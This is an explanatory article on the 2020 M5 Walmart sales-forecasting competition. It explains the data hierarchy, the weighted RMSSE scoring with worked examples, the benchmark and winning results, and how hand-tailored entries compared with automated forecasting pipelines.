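# The M5 forecasting competition: hand-tailored forecasts against automated pipelines

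## What the competition asked forecasters to do

The M5 accuracy competition was a public forecasting contest that ran from March to June 2020. The organisers released a little over five years of daily sales records from the American retailer Walmart and asked entrants to forecast sales for the following 28 days. More than 5,500 teams took part. Most of the leading teams built a system by hand for this data set, while a group at Google entered software that took in the data and returned forecasts without human adjustment. The contest is therefore a useful test of whether software that makes its own modelling choices can forecast as well as people who tailor a system to the data, which matters to businesses with thousands of products and few analysts.

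M5 was the fifth of the M competitions, a series that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. The organisers give all entrants the same historical data, withhold the data that follows, and compare the forecasts with it. For decades the main lesson was that simple methods do about as well as complex ones. According to Nikolopoulos, M5 largely contradicted this. The fourth contest, in 2018, had already weakened the lesson, because its two best entries relied on machine learning. But *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) points out that those entrants had adapted their methods to forecasting, and that off-the-shelf machine learning did poorly. Practitioners complained that the fourth contest had too few daily and weekly series and gave entrants no prices, holidays or product groupings. M5 supplied all of these. It also moved to Kaggle,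 an online platform where data scientists compete for prizes and discuss their methods in public.

### The sales data

The data cover 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores (four in California, three in Texas and three in Wisconsin). The products fall into three categories (foods, household goods and hobbies) and seven departments. Each basic series gives the number of units of one product that one store sold each day, and there are 30,490 such series. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the data in detail.

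A store manager ordering stock needs forecasts at that level of detail. A regional warehouse needs the sum over several stores, and head office may care mostly about the total. The organisers therefore added up the 30,490 series by place and type of product in 12 ways, called aggregation levels, which together contain 42,840 series.

| Level | What each series counts | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
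| 1 | All sales together | 1 |
| 2 | One state | 3 |
| 3 | One store | 10 |
| 4 | One category | 3 |
| 5 | One department | 7 |
| 6 | One category in one state | 9 |
| 7 | One department in one state | 21 |
| 8 | One category in one store | 30 |
| 9 | One department in one store | 70 |
| 10 | One product in all stores | 3,049 |
| 11 | One product in one state | 9,147 |
| 12 | One product in one store | 30,490 |

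Teams submitted forecasts only for level 12, with 28 daily forecasts for each of its 30,490 series, or 853,720 numbers in all. Adding these up gave the forecasts for the other 11 levels. This kept every team's forecasts consistent, since a product's forecasts for the ten stores had to add up to its overall forecast. Teams could still work in any order. They could forecast each product in each store and add upwards, which is bottom-up forecasting, or forecast total sales first and divide the total among the products.

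When detailed forecasts are added up, most of their errors cancel if the forecasts are too high for some products and too low for others, roughly at random. But if every forecast is 5% too low, the total is also 5% too low. A bias that small is very hard to see in the forecast for a single product that sells once or twice a week.

Besides past sales, teams received several explanatory variables, meaning other information that might help to predict sales:

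- the calendar, with the date, weekday, week number, month and year;
- special events and holidays, such as the Super Bowl, Valentine's Day and Orthodox Easter, with a label for sporting, cultural, national or religious events;
- the price of each product in each store, as a weekly average, with no price for weeks when the store did not sell the product;
- for each state and day, whether shoppers could buy food with SNAP benefits. SNAP is the federal food-assistance programme, and many states spread its monthly payments over ten days.

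The forecaster still has plenty to work out. For example, the calendar file marks the date of Orthodox Easter, but a person or a program has to determine whether sales rise on that day or three days earlier, and whether toys follow the same pattern as food.

According to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page, most of the series are intermittent, meaning that they include many days with no sales. The fourth M competition had excluded such series. Suppose a store sells a model-aeroplane kit, with daily sales over a fortnight of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. That is four kits in 14 days, or about 0.29 a day. A forecast of zero for every day would be exactly right on 11 of the 14 days but useless for ordering stock. The organisers wanted forecasts of average sales and picked an error measure that rewards them. But an average is hard to estimate from four sales, and it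 is even harder to tell whether a price cut has raised it from 0.29 to 0.4.

### The timetable and the rules

The 2020 contest used sales from 2011 to 2016. On 3 March 2020 the organisers released the first 1,913 days, which ended on 24 April 2016, and the validation phase began. Teams had to forecast sales for the following 28 days and could submit up to five times a day. Kaggle scored each attempt against the hidden sales and showed the result on a live public leaderboard, so teams could see at once whether a change had helped. Makridakis and colleagues think teams should ideally use such a leaderboard to assess a method, not to tune it. A team that keeps adjusting its method to one particular month ends up fitting chance variation in that month's sales.

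On 1 June the organisers published the actual sales for those 28 days, and the test phase began. Teams could retrain their models on this data before forecasting the next 28 days, from 23 May to 19 June 2016. This phase had no leaderboard, and teams did not learn their scores until the contest closed on 30 June.

Each team chose one submission to determine its final rank. If a team didn't choose, Kaggle used the submission that had scored best in the validation phase. A team that produced an excellent forecast in June but failed to recognise it among its twenty others would get no credit for it. That seems fair, because a real business also has to commit to one forecast before it knows the answer. M5 therefore tested how well teams judged their models as well as how well the models forecast, and an automated pipeline has to choose among models as well as build them.

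The organisers picked the forecast period at random, but required more than five years of history before it and at least two special events in the validation and test periods. The final 28 days included Memorial Day, part of Ramadan and the NBA basketball finals. To collect a prize, a team also had to submit its code and an explanation of its method, although companies with proprietary software could instead submit a detailed description and a program that reproduced their forecasts.

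### How the models learn

Most of the leading entries used gradient-boosted trees. A regression tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is Saturday, whether the price is below $2, or whether the store sold any of the item last week. Each path through the questions ends in a forecast, typically the average of past sales on days with the same answers. One small tree gives a crude forecast. *Monitoring Machine Learning Forecasts for Platform Data Streams* (2024) describes gradient boosting as fitting small trees one after another, each to the errors left by the earlier trees.

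For example, if the first tree forecasts 5 units for a Saturday when the store sold 8, the error is 3. If errors like this are common on SNAP days, the second tree might add 2 units on those days, which raises the forecast to 7 and leaves an error of 1 for later trees to reduce. The general formula is F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η·h_m(x), where x stands for the inputs, F_{m−1} is the forecast so far, h_m is the new tree, and η is a number, usually well below 1, that shrinks each correction to limit the influence of any single tree. The usual tool in M5 was LightGBM, a software library for building such trees. Makridakis and colleagues attribute its popularity to its speed, its ability to handle numbers, yes-or-no flags and categories together, and the fairly small number of settings that need tuning.

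Neural networks were the main alternative. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed curve to the result, and training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the forecast error. Before a tree model can learn, somebody has to turn the sales history into a table whose columns, called features, hold values such as "sales seven days ago" or "average over the last four weeks". Bojer (2022) explains in *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods* that neural forecasting methods can process the series directly and produce useful summaries of it themselves. They therefore leave less of this work to people, which makes more of the forecasting process automatic.

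Either kind of model can learn from one series or from many. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, call these approaches local and global. Forecasters also call the global approach cross-learning. A local approach to M5 needs 30,490 separate models, and the model for the aeroplane kit has only a handful of sales to learn from, too few to show how Valentine's Day affects demand. A single model for all the products in a store learns from thousands of series that go through the same holidays and price changes, and it can apply what it learns to the kit. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which series to group together.

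Forecasters also have to choose how to predict all 28 days. Meisenbacher, Turowski and colleagues (2022), in *Review of Automated Time Series Forecasting Pipelines*, describe two common strategies. In recursive forecasting, one model predicts the next day's sales, then uses that prediction as if it were real data to help predict the day after. This lets the model use values for the days just before each forecast, but an early error can carry forward through the month. In direct forecasting, a separate model predicts each future day from data the forecaster already has. Errors don't carry forward, but the model for day 28 cannot use sales from the 27 days before it.

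Forecasters choose among these options by testing them on past data. In cross-validation on past windows, a team might train a model on days 1 to 1,885, forecast days 1,886 to 1,913 and measure the error. It then moves the window back 28 days and repeats the test, perhaps four or five times. The training data must always come before the window, because a model trained on sales from May will look unreasonably good at forecasting the preceding April. These tests are meant to catch overfitting, which is when a model matches the quirks of its training data and then forecasts badly. Several windows give a team far better protection than a leaderboard that covers one month, and Makridakis and colleagues regard sound testing of this kind as critical to doing well in M5.

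### Hand-tailored and automated pipelines

Meisenbacher and colleagues divide the design of a forecasting system into a pipeline of five stages. The first, preprocessing, deals with missing or strange values, such as a day with 200 sales that could be a recording error or a successful promotion. The second is constructing features. The third is choosing settings, or hyperparameters, such as the number of trees and the size of each. The fourth is choosing the forecasting method, and the fifth is combining forecasts by averaging several models, so that one bad forecast does less damage. In practice, people go back and forth between the stages many times.

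In a hand-tailored entry, people make these choices for the specific data set. An automated pipeline takes in data and returns forecasts, making the choices by fixed rules or by search. Software that searches is called AutoML, short for automated machine learning. It picks a combination from a menu of options, trains the model and scores it on held-back data. Then it tries another combination, often using the earlier scores to choose it. When its computing budget runs out, it keeps the best model or combines the best few. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, and six options at each of five stages already give 7,776 pipelines.

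Meisenbacher and colleagues reviewed 63 articles on automated forecasting and found that most covered only two or three of the five stages. Bojer breaks forecasting systems into smaller parts and includes choices that the five-stage scheme does not list separately, such as which series to pool, how much weight to give older data, and whether to adjust the model's forecasts afterward.

*AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) rates machine-learning tools on a scale from 0 to 6. At level 0, people program everything themselves. Level 3 tools choose and tune models in one step, and level 4 tools also construct features. A level 5 tool would also build the training examples, and a level 6 tool would decide what to predict and explain the results to the user. In 2020 most tools were at level 4 or below, and Karmaker and colleagues could not name one at level 6. M5 did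 not test that last step, because the organisers had already decided what to forecast, how far ahead and how to measure success, and had put the data in order for every entrant, human or automated. A company that buys an automated pipeline will still have to do this work.

People also decide what the software may search over. *Whither AutoML?* (2021) reports interviews with AutoML users, several of whom limited the search by hand because a full search took too much time and computing. One user, working to a fixed time limit, found that a larger menu of options gave worse results because the software had to skip some of them. Google's M5 entry also depended on human design. Its engineers put a good deal of expertise into the system before it was run on the Walmart data, designing a menu of neural-network components especially for forecasting. Liang and Lu (2020), in *Using AutoML for Time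 Series Forecasting*, call the system fully automated because, once built, it went from data to finished model "with no human intervention".

Newer systems automate more of the forecaster's choices, but people still do much of the work of designing them. *TimeCopilot* (2025) presents software in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, decides which features to examine, which models to try and how to compare them. In *LLM Agents for Time-Series*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) survey 47 papers on such agents, for forecasting and related tasks. They conclude that the practical question is shifting from which model to use to how to design the agent's structure, tools and memory for each task.

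Both hand-tailored and automated forecasts depend on human choices, so for M5 it is more helpful to ask when people made them. The hand-tailoring teams made theirs while looking at the Walmart data and could revise them for almost four months. The designers of an automated pipeline make their choices beforehand, for any data set, and must then leave the pipeline unchanged. If they change the options it chooses from after seeing how it performs on Walmart's sales, they are tailoring too.

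## How the forecasts were scored

Kaggle scored each team's 853,720 forecasts with a single number, where lower was better. It measured the error on each of the 42,840 series, scaled so that one slow-selling product could be compared with a whole state, and then averaged the errors, giving more weight to series that brought in more money. These details matter when comparing people with software because a team could gain a lot by fitting its forecasts to the formula.

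### The error on one series

The organisers measured the error on each series with the root mean squared scaled error, or RMSSE:

RMSSE = √(A ÷ B)

A = (1/h) × Σ (y_t − ŷ_t)², summed over the forecast days, t = n+1 to n+h

B = (1/(n−1)) × Σ (y_t − y_{t−1})², summed over the past days, t = 2 to n

Here y_t is the actual sales on day t, ŷ_t is the forecast, n is the number of days of history and h is the number of days to forecast (28). A is the average squared error of the forecast. B is the average squared error of the naive forecast, which predicts that each day's sales will equal the previous day's. If a forecast is typically wrong by 6 units and sales typically change by 8 units from one day to the next, the RMSSE is 6/8, or 0.75.

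Dividing by B makes errors comparable across series. An error of 50 units would be huge in a sales forecast for one board game but tiny in one for a whole state. RMSSE also works on days with no sales, when percentage errors can't be calculated because they divide by the day's sales. It fails only if a series never changes.

The naive forecast in B predicts only one day ahead, using the previous day's actual sales, while the teams had to forecast up to 28 days ahead. A forecast with an RMSSE a little above 1 could therefore still be much better than repeating the last known day's sales for four weeks.

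Comparing each day with the previous day is also debatable for a shop, where Saturday's sales rarely resemble Friday's. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, compares each day with the same weekday a week earlier. The choice can't change which of two forecasts is better on a single series, since B is the same for both, but it does change how much each series contributes to the average. A series with a big jump every Saturday has a large B under the M5 rule, so its errors look small.

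Many products went on sale after the data begin, so their records start with zeros. The organisers computed B for these products only from the first day with a sale. Suppose a board game's 100-day record has 95 zeros followed by sales of 2, 5, 2, 5 and 2. From the first sale onward, sales change by 3 every day, so B is 9 and its square root is 3. Over all 100 days, almost every change is zero, so B drops to about 0.4 and its square root to about 0.64. Including the zeros from before the game went on sale would therefore make every forecasting error count almost five times as much.

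### From 42,840 errors to one score

The final score is the weighted root mean squared scaled error, or WRMSSE. It is the sum of every series' RMSSE multiplied by a weight. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, write the weight of series i as:

w_i = (1/12) × (dollar sales of series i ÷ total dollar sales)

Dollar sales are units sold times price over the last 28 days of the training data. In the test phase, these were the 28 days that teams had forecast in the validation phase. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting Via Latent Mean Encoding* (2025) still uses WRMSSE as its main measure, with weights from the same window.

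This formula weights all 12 aggregation levels equally, because each level contains every dollar of sales exactly once. The sales of the three states add up to the total, as do those of the ten stores and those of the 30,490 product-store series. The shares within each level therefore sum to 1, and the level's weights sum to one twelfth. Makridakis and colleagues saw no obvious reason to favour any level, since M5 was not about one particular business decision.

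Because every level has the same weight, the single series for total sales has as much influence on the score as all 30,490 bottom-level series combined. Levels 1 to 9 contain only 154 series but make up three quarters of the weight.

### A worked example

In this example, a store sells only two products, a bottle of juice at $1 and the board game at $18. The store has five days of history and two days to forecast.

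| Units sold | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 (to forecast) | Day 7 (to forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice | 16 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Board game | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Both together | 18 | 25 | 26 | 25 | 18 | 23 | 22 |

Juice sales change by 4 units every day, so B is 16 and its square root is 4. The square root of B for the game is 3. The combined sales change by 7, 1, 1 and 7 units, whose squares average 25, so B is 25 and its square root is 5.

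Over the five days the store sells 96 bottles for $96 and 16 games for $288, so the game brings in 75% of the money. The store has two levels, products and total, so each level gets half the weight. The total has a weight of 0.5, the game 0.375 and the juice 0.125.

Suppose the forecaster predicts sales of 20 bottles of juice and 2 games on day 6, and 18 bottles and 5 games on day 7. The juice forecast is 2 too high on day 6 and 2 too low on day 7. The squared errors average 4, and the square root of that is 2, so the RMSSE is 2/4 = 0.5. The game forecast is 3 too low and then 3 too high, so its RMSSE is 3/3 = 1. For the two products together, the forecasts are 22 and 23, against actual sales of 23 and 22. The error is only 1 unit each day, so the RMSSE is 1/5 = 0.2.

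The weighted score is 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.375 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.54.

Next, raise every product forecast by one unit.

| Series | Weight | Errors, original forecast | RMSSE | Errors, one unit higher | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice | 0.125 | +2, −2 | 0.50 | +3, −1 | 0.56 |
| Board game | 0.375 | −3, +3 | 1.00 | −2, +4 | 1.05 |
| Both together | 0.5 | −1, +1 | 0.20 | +1, +3 | 0.45 |
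| Weighted score | | | 0.54 | | 0.69 |

The errors on the two products barely change, while the error on the total more than doubles. The total accounts for about four fifths of the worsening in the score.

The original errors went in opposite directions on both days by luck. If errors of typical size 2 and 3 were independent, the typical error on the total would be √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. That is less than 5 because independent errors partly cancel, whereas one extra unit on each product always adds two units to the total.

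When forecasts are added together, the total error from bias grows faster with the number of products than the total from independent errors. For N products with independent errors of typical size s, the error on the total is about s√N, but a bias of b on each product adds up to bN. With 3,049 products and a typical error of one unit, the independent errors come to about 55 units, while a bias of 0.05 units per product comes to about 152.

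Bias is not the only way for products to share errors. A storm can keep customers away from a whole region, and every forecast for that day is then too high. In general, the squared error of a total is:

(Σ e_i)² = Σ e_i² + Σ e_i e_j

where e_i is the error on product i and the last sum runs over all pairs of different products, counting each pair in both orders. Ma and Fildes make the same split, with covariances in the second part, and point out that ordinary training minimises the first part and ignores the second. The 30,490 bottom-level series form about 465 million distinct pairs, so even a faint tendency to be wrong together can dominate the error on total sales.

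### What the measure rewards

Squared errors favour forecasts of the mean, while absolute errors favour forecasts of the median, the middle value when the days are sorted by sales. The difference matters a great deal for products that sell on few days. The model-aeroplane kit described earlier sold four units in 14 days and none on 11 of those days, so its median is zero. The absolute errors add up to 4 for a forecast of zero every day and about 6.3 for a forecast of the mean, 0.29, so the useless zero forecast scores better on that measure. The squared errors add up to 6 for the zero forecast and about 4.9 for the mean, so the useful forecast scores better under RMSSE.

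*The objectives of forecasting* (2012), a blog post from the software company SAS, describes a comparison by the researcher Teunter on 5,000 products with intermittent demand. A forecast of zero in every period had a lower error than a moving average, exponential smoothing and several methods designed for intermittent demand. Hewamalage and colleagues found something similar when they scored the M5 entries with SMAPE, a percentage measure used in the fourth M competition. They multiplied each method's product-store forecasts by whatever number gave the lowest error, and for every method that number was zero. An automated pipeline that searched for the lowest SMAPE on this data could end up forecasting zero sales for every product, and Walmart would stock nothing if it followed those forecasts.

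WRMSSE also gives more weight to products that bring in more revenue, either because they are expensive or because they sell fast. In the example, a given improvement in RMSSE counts three times as much for the game as for the juice, although the store sells six bottles of juice for every game. Makridakis and colleagues defend the dollar weights by arguing that a retailer gains most from good forecasts of its most valuable series. That seems reasonable for a retailer as a whole, but a store manager who also has to order cheap items may see it differently.

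Because the levels are weighted equally, the score depends heavily on getting total sales right. Matthias Anderer, who finished second, forecast total sales separately and then shifted the product forecasts so that their sum came close to that forecast. In *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts*, Anderer and Li (2021) describe this as a deliberate choice. They call the product forecasts "mutable" and accept some loss of accuracy there in exchange for a better overall score.

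The leading teams' scores also differed far more at the top level than at the bottom. Among the best 50 teams, scores ranged from 0.162 to 0.359 for total sales, but only from 0.875 to 0.912 at the product-store level. Because both levels had the same weight, a strong forecast of total sales could make up for fairly mediocre product forecasts.

### How the weights affected the ranking

Makridakis and colleagues also compared the 50 leading teams without the weights. They ranked the methods by RMSSE on each of the 42,840 series, then averaged each method's ranks. They included ES_bu, the best of the organisers' benchmarks. ES_bu automatically selects a form of exponential smoothing (an average of past sales that gives recent days more weight) for each product in each store, then adds up the forecasts.

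| Official place (WRMSSE) | Place among the 50 teams by average rank |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 17 |
| 5 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 11 | 3 |
| 48 | 5 |

The winner drops to 13th and the runner-up to 47th, below even ES_bu. The team that officially came 48th rises to fifth. Makridakis and colleagues conclude that the winning teams did best on expensive and fast-selling products.

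The dollar weights are only part of the reason. The average-rank comparison counts every series equally, so levels 10 to 12, which contain 99.6% of the series, almost entirely determine the result. Total sales, which has one twelfth of the weight in WRMSSE, is only one of 42,840 series here. Ranks also don't reflect the size of an advantage, so a method gains as much from a small advantage on a board game as from a large one on food sales in California. The differences between methods are also modest. The average ranks of the 51 methods all lie roughly between 22 and 30, and a method no better or worse than the rest would average 26.

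*Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (Kolassa, 2021) compares the top entries with ES_bu series by series. The winner had a lower squared error than ES_bu on 58.5% of the series, and the runner-up on only 6.7%. Kolassa attributes the runner-up's result partly to its submission file, which contained only whole numbers. A whole-number forecast for the aeroplane kit has to be 0 or 1, and both are worse than 0.29. The runner-up's low average rank therefore probably reflects rounding as well as a deliberate focus on the totals.

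Hewamalage and colleagues measured the effect of the scoring rule more broadly, by ranking M5 methods under nine different error measures. They compared the rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and is around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the official ranking and one based on RMSSE without dollar weights was 0.73. With SMAPE it was 0.49, and with the average absolute error weighted by price it was 0.50. The last figure is striking, because an error in dollars is also a natural thing for a retailer to care about, and it would have produced a rather different list of winners. (Rankings based on M5 data also shift from one sample or period to the next, so these correlations are themselves uncertain.)

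A company that wants forecasts for ordering stock would do better to look only at level 12, where the sixth-placed team had the lowest error.

### Optimising the stated measure

Ordinary squared-error training on the M5 data measures the error for each product in each store on each day separately. It does not weight the errors by the product's revenue or combine them across products and stores. A system trained this way therefore minimises a different measure from the one the organisers used to score it, and a rival trained on the organisers' measure has an advantage even if its models are otherwise no better.

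Sprangers, Wadman and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical forecasting at scale*, isolated the benefit of including sales totals in training. They trained one set of LightGBM models on the M5 data to minimise the usual squared error on individual products, and another to minimise an average of squared errors over the products and all their totals. They tuned both automatically and trained each ten times from different random starting points. Including the totals reduced the error by up to 20% at the aggregate levels and by 13% across all series, and left the product-level error almost unchanged. They measured these errors without the M5 scaling and dollar weights, so the figures don't translate directly into WRMSSE.

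In the two-product store, the training signal for juice under the formula of Sprangers and colleagues would be three quarters of the juice error plus one quarter of the game error. On day 7 the biased forecast is 1 bottle too low for juice and 4 units too high for the game. Ordinary training would raise the juice forecast, but the combined signal of 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 4 = +0.25 lowers it slightly, because the store's total is already 3 units too high.

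A pipeline can become more accurate even if its training method is fixed. When Sprangers and colleagues kept the ordinary training and used the combined error only to tune the models and decide when to stop training, errors still fell by up to about 5%. But models trained on random groupings of products did about 5% worse than models that ignored groups, so the choice of groups matters.

Either a person or a program can tune forecasts to the competition's score, WRMSSE. A person can write a custom training objective, or lower the forecasts for a state if they look too high. A program can search for the lowest WRMSSE if its designers let users supply their own scoring formula and product groupings, and it may be able to try many more candidates than a person would. But some automated pipelines may offer only standard error measures on individual series. If such a pipeline loses to a hand-tailored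 entry in M5, the gap in scores combines the effects of weaker forecasting and a different target, and only a rerun with the same target for both can separate them.

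## What the results were and how well simple automatic methods did

An undergraduate student in South Korea won the competition with a score of 0.520. The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks, ES_bu, scored 0.671, so the winner's error was about 22% lower.

| Entry | WRMSSE | Error compared with ES_bu |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 0.520 | 22.4% lower |
| 2nd place | 0.528 | 21.3% lower |
| 5th place | 0.536 | 20.1% lower |
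| 6th place | 0.544 | 18.9% lower |
| 50th place | 0.576 | 14.2% lower |
| ES_bu | 0.671 | – |
| Seasonal naive (repeats the last week) | 0.847 | 26% higher |
| Naive (repeats the last day) | 1.752 | 161% higher |

Only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat ES_bu. Makridakis and colleagues count 249 teams that beat it by more than 5%, 106 by more than 10%, 42 by more than 15% and five by more than 20%. More than half of the teams finished behind the naive forecast, although many had dropped out or chosen a poor submission. The naive forecast was very bad because it repeated sales from the last known day, Sunday 22 May 2016, for all four weeks.

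These scores come from the organisers' preprint of October 2020. Their final account, *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022), was published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. *Wielding Occam's razor* (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021, revised July 2022) cites the final account and puts the winner's gain over ES_bu at 22.4% overall and 3.4% at the product-store level, both of which agree with the preprint.

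### How ES_bu works

ES_bu is itself an automated pipeline that follows fixed rules, with no adjustments for Walmart. It uses only past sales, not prices, holidays or SNAP days.

The basic method, simple exponential smoothing, keeps a running estimate of average sales, called the level, and updates it every day:

new level = a × today's sales + (1 − a) × old level

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and determines how fast the estimate reacts. Suppose the level for the model-aeroplane kit is 0.29 and a is 0.1. If the store sells one kit today, the level rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.29, or about 0.36. If it sells none tomorrow, the level falls to about 0.32. The forecast for each of the next 28 days is the latest level.

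More elaborate versions include a trend, or a weekly pattern with an adjustment for each weekday. Petropoulos and colleagues list 30 versions, which differ in whether they have these parts and whether they add or multiply them. The multiplicative versions don't work for series that contain zeros, which left six candidates in their own tests on the M5 data. (The organisers used different software, so their list may have differed.)

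For each product in each store, ES_bu works as follows:

1. It fits every candidate model to the sales history, looking for the values of a and the other parameters that best explain each day's sales from the days before.
2. It scores the candidates with an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and keeps the best one.
3. It forecasts the next 28 days with that model.

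It then adds up the 30,490 sets of forecasts to get the other 11 levels.

In the second step, the program chooses a model, as a human modeller otherwise would. The best-known criterion, Akaike's, is AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes the observed sales. A lower AIC is better. If the errors follow a normal distribution, AIC equals n ln(MSE) + 2k plus a constant, where n is the number of days and MSE is the mean squared error. A weekly pattern needs about seven extra parameters, which adds 14 to the AIC. To be worth including, the pattern has to reduce the MSE by about 0.7% for a product with 1,941 days of history, or almost 7% for one with only 200. The program can therefore decide how complicated a model to use for each product without holding back any data for testing.

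This way of selecting models, which Rob Hyndman and colleagues published in 2002, finished ahead of 92.5% of the teams in M5 in 2020.

### How the other benchmarks did

The organisers' 24 benchmarks were 16 statistical methods, four machine-learning methods and four averages of other benchmarks. Several used ARIMA, a family of models that predict from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. The benchmarks marked "top-down" divided a forecast of total sales among the products according to their shares of the last 28 days' sales. The rest were bottom-up, except for one average that mixed the two approaches.

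| Benchmark | Total sales (level 1) | Product-store (level 12) | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES_bu | 0.426 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| Exponential smoothing, top-down, with events and SNAP | 0.350 | 0.917 | 0.679 |
| Average of ES_bu and top-down exponential smoothing | 0.444 | 0.905 | 0.682 |
| ARIMA, top-down, with events and SNAP | 0.374 | 0.912 | 0.691 |
| Exponential smoothing, top-down | 0.470 | 0.915 | 0.720 |
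| Average of ES_bu and bottom-up ARIMA | 0.522 | 0.907 | 0.723 |
| Average of top-down exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 0.517 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| ARIMA, top-down | 0.615 | 0.910 | 0.796 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.560 | 1.176 | 0.847 |
| ARIMA, bottom-up | 0.829 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Average of the two neural-network benchmarks | 0.886 | 0.921 | 0.953 |
| Six methods designed for intermittent sales | 0.900–0.911 | 0.919–0.928 | 0.955–0.961 |
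| Moving average | 0.891 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Neural network, one for all series | 0.882 | 0.920 | 0.961 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 0.921 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| Neural networks, separate for each series | 0.892 | 0.943 | 0.977 |
| Random forests, separate for each series | 0.960 | 0.940 | 1.010 |
| Random forest, one for all series | 1.062 | 0.932 | 1.065 |
| Naive | 1.967 | 1.253 | 1.752 |

All four machine-learning benchmarks did worse than a moving average. Two were neural networks and two were random forests, which average the forecasts of many regression trees grown on random samples of the data. Neither machine learning nor cross-learning, which means training one model across all series, was enough to do well in M5. The cross-learned neural network did slightly better than networks trained separately on each series, but the cross-learned random forest did worse than separate forests.

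These were fairly weak examples of machine learning, however. The organisers picked their benchmarks partly for ease of use and low computing needs. The models used 14 days of past sales, without information on prices, holidays or days of the week. The two that learned across series trained on three randomly chosen windows from each series, or about 91,000 examples from a data set with some 59 million daily figures. Their poor scores are weak evidence of what a well-designed automated pipeline could do with the same data.

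At the product-store level, the machine-learning benchmarks were only slightly less accurate than ES_bu. Most of the overall gap came from the totals, where they did about as badly as simple exponential smoothing. That method doesn't model a weekly pattern, so the machine-learning benchmarks had probably missed much of the weekly cycle too.

The same problem seems to explain the gap between ES_bu and bottom-up ARIMA. Both pick a model for each product automatically, and they scored 0.915 and 0.917 at the product-store level, yet ARIMA's error on total sales was almost twice as large. A Saturday increase of 0.1 units is almost impossible to see in one slow-selling product, but it adds up to about 3,000 units across 30,490 series, and a program that misses it in each series also misses it in the total.

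Makridakis and colleagues likewise regard the weekly pattern as the most important factor in the benchmarks' overall scores. Seasonal naive, which repeats the last week's sales, scored better overall than all six methods designed for intermittent sales. But at the product-store level, its error was 27% higher than that of Croston's method, the standard method for intermittent sales, which forecasts the size of each sale and the time between sales separately. A store manager who chose between the two by overall score would therefore pick the less accurate one for forecasting individual products.

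### Where the leading teams gained

The leading teams' advantage over ES_bu also came mostly from the totals. On average, the top 50 teams improved on ES_bu by 40% for total sales, by about 23% at levels 5 to 7, and by only 3% at levels 10 to 12. The winner's results followed the same pattern.

| Level | Winner | ES_bu | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (total) | 0.199 | 0.426 | 53% |
| 2 (state) | 0.310 | 0.514 | 40% |
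| 3 (store) | 0.400 | 0.580 | 31% |
| 4 (category) | 0.277 | 0.478 | 42% |
| 5 (department) | 0.365 | 0.557 | 34% |
| 6 (state and category) | 0.390 | 0.577 | 32% |
| 7 (state and department) | 0.474 | 0.654 | 28% |
| 8 (store and category) | 0.480 | 0.643 | 25% |
| 9 (store and department) | 0.573 | 0.728 | 21% |
| 10 (product) | 0.966 | 1.012 | 5% |
| 11 (product and state) | 0.929 | 0.969 | 4% |
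| 12 (product and store) | 0.884 | 0.915 | 3% |

More than 90% of the winner's lead over ES_bu came from levels 1 to 9. The best product-store score among the top 50 was 0.875, only about 4% better than ES_bu's. At levels 10, 11 and 12, the runner-up did worse than the benchmark that averages two automatic exponential smoothing forecasts.

A 3% gain on individual products may still reflect much better forecasts, because most of the error on a slow-selling product comes from chance. Suppose that daily sales of the aeroplane kit follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.29. A perfect forecast of 0.29 has a typical error of √0.29, or 0.539. A forecast of 0.35 is about a fifth too high, but its typical error is √(0.29 + 0.06²), or 0.542, which is only 0.6% worse. If thousands of products share such a bias, however, it adds up, so removing it could greatly improve a team's forecast of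 total sales while hardly changing its score on any one product.

The forecasts probably still had room to improve. Makridakis and colleagues found that even the leading teams made larger errors at weekends, and concluded that the teams had missed part of the weekly pattern. That may be right, but weekends are also busy, and random errors tend to be larger on busy days.

### How much credit the simple methods deserve

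The organisers emphasised the top of the leaderboard. In the third and fourth M competitions, the winners had beaten the corresponding benchmarks by less than 10%. In M5, all the top 50 beat ES_bu by more than 14%, and the organisers call the five gains above 20% "a clear victory over the rest". Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, also see M5 as strong evidence that complex methods can be more accurate than simple ones. They surveyed forecasting experts, and the 17 who replied most often mentioned the data set when asked why machine learning had done better this time.

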